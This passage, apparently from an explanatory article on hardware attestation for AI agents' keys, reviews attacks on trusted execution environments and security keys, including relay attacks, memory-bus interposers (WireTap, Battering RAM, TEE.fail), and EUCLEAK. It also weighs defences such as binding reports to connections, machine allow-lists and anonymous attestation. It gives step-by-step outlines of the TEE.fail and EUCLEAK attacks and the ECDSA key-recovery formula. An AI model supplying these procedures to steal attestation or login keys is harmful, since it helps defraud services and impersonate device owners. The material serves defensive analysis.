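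Ganesan also requires a person to approve high-risk actions with a passkey, and malware with the user's ordinary privileges can't forge that approval. For other actions, Ganesan suggests studying agents that run in lightweight virtual machines with their own attestation, so that other programs on the laptop are outside the agent's environment. The design's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights, which is a large exclusion for developers because they often install software with those rights.

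### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A TEE can prove which program is using the key, but an attacker may try to present one machine's proof as another's. Suppose an attacker has altered an agent on machine *A* and rents machine *G*, which runs the approved version. In a *relay attack*, *A* forwards the hotel's random number to *G* and returns *G*'s genuine report as its own. The random number doesn't prevent this, because *G* produces the report while the hotel is waiting. The hotel then sends Maria's passport details to *A*.

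The remedy is to tie the report to the encrypted connection. *G* creates the connection's key pair inside its protected memory and puts the public key's fingerprint in the report. If *A* opens a connection with its own key, the fingerprints don't match and the hotel closes the connection. If *A* instead passes the encrypted traffic through to *G*, it can't read the traffic or alter it unnoticed, so it is no more dangerous than any other network equipment on the route.

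The hotel also has to check before it sends anything sensitive. Xie and colleagues found that earlier attested gateways for language models let the client verify them only after it had sent its request, so a client that discovered a mismatch had already disclosed its secrets.

Machines with several processors also need a link between the processors' attestation reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) passed off an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in a different computer as their own. Bodea's platform guards against this by tying the graphics processor's report to the main processor's. This protection fails if the attacker can forge the main processor's report, which Chuang and colleagues could also do.

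### How to read a secret from encrypted memory

These physical attacks on TEEs target the encrypted data in memory modules. They use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or change the signals passing through.

Seeing encrypted data should reveal nothing. On current servers, however, the encrypted value depends only on the encryption key, the memory address and the data:

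*c* = E(*K*, *address*, *data*).

If the same data is written to the same address again, the ciphertext *c* is the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the consumer version of SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, resisted such attacks because its encryption also used a value that changed with every write. That version was slower, and Intel has discontinued it. According to Chuang and colleagues, the server version dropped this protection to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

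Their attack on Intel servers has four steps:

1. The attacker builds an interposer with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts, and connects it to an old logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals.
2. The attacker alters the operating system so that the data of interest goes to the memory module under observation, and forces the processor to fetch it from there rather than from its internal cache.
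3. Intel's attestation software signs a message. As part of this, it uses a secret random number *k* in small pieces, looking up a stored value for each piece. The attacker has recorded how the stored values look when encrypted, so each lookup reveals a piece of *k*.
4. The attacker computes the private key from *k*.

The last step takes one line of algebra. In ECDSA, a common signature method, a signature on a message with fingerprint *h* consists of two numbers, *r* and

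*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*,

where *d* is the private key and *N* is a fixed public number. Anyone who knows *k* can rearrange this to get

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

Observing one signature is therefore enough to steal the key. With it, the researchers could sign a report claiming that any software was running in an Intel TEE, regardless of what was actually running or on which computer. Their key came from a machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", so a verifier had no reason to reject the report.

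The researchers also tested the consequences for real services. On BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, a dishonest operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection. On Secret, a blockchain meant to keep computation private, the researchers used a key extracted from one machine to obtain the master key for the whole network. They also ran a language model's chat interface outside any TEE, and it still passed attestation. An agent's owner could get a valid attestation report from such a service while the service's operator read every conversation.

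### Costs, access and the manufacturers' replies

TEE.fail was the third such attack published in autumn 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM had already broken TEEs on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5. WireTap only observes the traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it. According to its creators' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first and then, "with just a flip of a switch", redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

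The table includes EUCLEAK, an attack on security keys, for comparison.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Access needed | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Second-hand parts for under $1,000 | The server's memory slots | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | A custom board for under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory |
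| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Parts for under $1,000 | The memory slots and control of the operating system | Attestation keys on Intel; an application's signing keys on AMD |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Security keys and other devices with Infineon chips | About €10,000, plus an oscilloscope for €30,000 that a cheaper one could probably replace | A few minutes with the opened device | The private key for one account |

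The WireTap cost comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. These prices matter because people had argued that such attacks were too expensive to worry about. Earlier research put the cost of observing server memory at about $170,000. The attacks are also quick. TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to an account in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers helped create Battering RAM, warns that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

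Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised to stop these attacks. Intel (2025) pointed to its 2021 paper describing the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It said an optional integrity check on newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the encryption on processors already in use. AMD says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

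The companies disclosed the limit, so the attacks don't contradict the companies' guarantees. But the status "UpToDate" is the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench, so a relying party that sees only this status can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

### Opening a security key

Secure elements are simpler than server processors, and their makers design them to withstand a thief who has the chip. But in *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device used to log in to websites. Its secure element comes from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips.

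The attack also works by learning about *k*, but from a different source. While the chip signs, a probe half a millimetre wide picks up its electromagnetic signals. The signals reveal how long each step of computing *k*⁻¹ takes, and the time depends on the secret values. Roche describes how a thief could use this:

1. The thief obtains the victim's username and password, for example by phishing.
2. The thief takes the security key without the victim noticing, opens it and records its signals during several logins.
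3. The thief returns it.
4. The thief computes the private key, which took Roche about 24 hours and could take less than one, and can then log in as the victim without the device.

Opening the case broke some models, so the owner may notice the attack. The analysis is also difficult. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat Roche's work in two weeks with a homemade probe. The team captured the right signals but ran out of time before recovering a key. Roche had needed two years to develop the attack. Expertise is evidently a greater obstacle than equipment, although that would change if someone published a finished tool.

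The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 top-level certification evaluations of Infineon's chips. Roche also found it in Infineon's TPMs, the chips that would hold an agent's key on many laptops, but didn't extract a key from one. Infineon has since written a fix.

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the problem as moderate. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later aren't affected, but owners can't update older ones, and Yubico has no replacement programme. Both Yubico and Roche recommend that people keep using the affected keys rather than go without. A comparison with software theft supports this advice, because EUCLEAK requires the thief to handle each device in person, whereas the Nx malware collected secrets from about a thousand machines within hours.

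### Results from 2026

Some newer attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root seed for the key that signs their attestation reports. As the title suggests, a processor can prove that it has the latest updates and still be insecure. This is more worrying than TEE.fail for anyone who relies on these processors in a guarded data centre, because physical security doesn't prevent software attacks.

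In April, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published TDXRay. They found that a malicious cloud company could infer sensitive data from a virtual machine under Intel's TDX protection by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor, such as the cache. Intel replies in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance on writing software for the TEE. Protection then depends on the developers of the agent and of every library it uses following that guidance.

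In November, *Hello Again* (2026) presented an attack on the PINs that unlock Windows computers. Some laptops store security data on a flash memory chip with a counter that can only increase, which is meant to stop anyone from restoring an older version of the data. The researchers got around this protection by putting a custom circuit board between the flash chip and the rest of the laptop, which let them keep guessing the PIN. They tested the attack on a Framework Laptop 13 mainboard. On AMD systems, it works even if the flash chip has no flaw. On Windows, the same PIN can unlock a passkey, and in Ganesan's design a passkey signs the agent's mandate. A thief with the laptop might therefore be able to approve a new mandate as well as use the old one.

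### When the operator is the suspect

The risk from physical attacks depends on who has the machine. If Maria's agent runs on her own laptop, an attacker has to get hold of the laptop, and she may notice it is missing. If it runs in a large cloud company's data centre, the attacker needs help from the company's staff. If it runs on the server of a stranger she distrusts, that stranger already has the machine, control of its operating system and as much time as they like to attack it.

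Manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator. But Chuang and colleagues find that many blockchain projects use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, and often let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month, so an attack with equipment costing under $1,000 could easily pay for itself, and BuilderNet fails Guillemet's test of security by a wide margin.

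The sealed router AEGIS has a similar weak point. Xie and colleagues assume that the router's operator is malicious but exclude physical attacks. This is reasonable for their prototype, because its operator rents a cloud machine and cannot touch it. But an operator who ran the same code on their own server, with one of the affected processors, could extract the processor's attestation key and use it to sign reports for the approved code while reading every conversation.

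*TEE Anchor* argues that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic and proposes that organisations endorse particular machines instead. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects have been introducing related checks since the attack became public. Some projects verify that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre. Others are stricter and accept only listed processors known to be in a safe place, so a key extracted from any other processor is useless. Intel likewise suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines use.

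These checks work against a dishonest operator, but they require users to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, which brings back some of the trust that attestation was meant to remove. This is usually safer than trusting the operator, because a technician has less to gain and the two would have to cooperate in an attack. Relying on these checks also means that an honest small operator with a server at home can't prove its honesty by attestation alone.

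### Depending on the manufacturer's keys

Every check on an attestation report ends with a key that the manufacturer controls or has certified. If that key leaks, the hardware's other protections don't help, just as Microsoft's customers could do nothing about its stolen signing key. Ganesan acknowledges that the Agent Authenticator ultimately depends on these keys. The manufacturer, or a government able to compel it, could also certify a fake device.

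Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for both SGX and TDX relies on a single Intel-signed program, which is why one attack broke both. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced the extraction of a "Global Wrapping Key" from Gemini Lake, a family of Intel processors for inexpensive computers. The key decrypts the SGX keys of individual devices. Intel (2026) replied that the work relied on flaws it had already fixed and on machines without the recommended protections, and that only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, were affected. Intel (2024) gave much the same answer to an earlier claim about SGX's root keys.

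The usual remedy for a stolen key is revocation. The TEE.fail researchers had built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject these reports. But verifiers that had not downloaded the new lists, including the sample verification tool that came with the bot, still accepted them. Revocation also works only for keys known to be stolen, and a thief, unlike the researchers, would not publicise the theft.

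A relying party can reduce its dependence on one key by asking for a second proof without the same weakness. Yubico warns that an attacker could use EUCLEAK to recover a device's attestation key and create a fake YubiKey that passes as genuine. It suggests that organisations also ask for an attestation signed with RSA, a method the flaw doesn't affect. This protects against a flaw in one signature method, but not against a dishonest manufacturer, since Yubico vouches for both proofs. Protecting against a dishonest manufacturer would require a second proof from another company's hardware.

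### Tracking the owner through the device

Services can still track Maria's agent despite its separate login keys if it also shows each service a certificate that identifies its chip. Ganesan's design sends services a general protection level instead of the full hardware details, but this only partly solves the problem.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation*, which Ganesan names as a possible remedy, goes further. The chip holds a secret number *f* that the manufacturer has certified without learning it. For each service, the chip computes

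*P* = *B*ᶠ, with *B* = H(*service*),

using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out *f* from *P*. It sends *P* with a zero-knowledge proof that the manufacturer certified the number behind it. The hotel gets the same *P* on every visit and can recognise a returning customer. The pharmacy gets a different *P*, and the two can't discover that both came from one chip.

Anonymity makes stolen keys harder to deal with. If *f* becomes public, every service can compute *B*ᶠ and block any device that presents it. But if a thief extracts *f* and keeps it secret, nobody can trace the fake devices back to one broken chip.

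Anonymous attestation also conflicts with the lists of approved processors, which work only if each processor can be identified. The conflict matters less if servers use the lists and personal devices use anonymous attestation. Thousands of customers may share a processor in a data centre, so identifying it reveals little about Maria. Her laptop's chip identifies her almost as well as her name does, but she is unlikely to attack it physically to fool a hotel.

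### Agents without suitable hardware

Services that require attestation exclude agents on machines that can't provide it, such as old computers, cheap virtual machines and hardware from makers the service doesn't recognise. Owners can also lose access through no fault of their own. Intel has said its attestation service will flag the Gemini Lake problem, and some Gemini Lake processors no longer receive regular updates. A service that insists on a clean status could turn away people who bought an inexpensive computer with one of these processors.

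A large website could also use attestation to block competitors' agents. Yubico notes that organisations can already accept or reject security keys by model. If Amazon could demand proof of which agent was visiting, it could admit its own and refuse Perplexity's without guessing from the agent's behaviour.

Ganesan's assurance levels are a less drastic option because they let a service match its requirements to the risk. The booking site might let an agent with an ordinary software key make refundable bookings up to $100, require a key in a chip for more expensive ones, and ask for a person's approval before any non-refundable payment. The last rule would have given Maria a chance to refuse the suite, whatever hardware her agent used. If a service doesn't support the new login methods, the authenticator can get an older type of token through a broker, but it records those actions at a low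 assurance level.

Someone without a suitable machine could also rent a cloud server with a TEE. This would give the agent a high assurance level, but the person would have to pay a monthly bill and trust another company. Graded levels let more people take part only if services accept the lower ones. A website that loses money on fraud but nothing when it turns customers away has little reason to do so.
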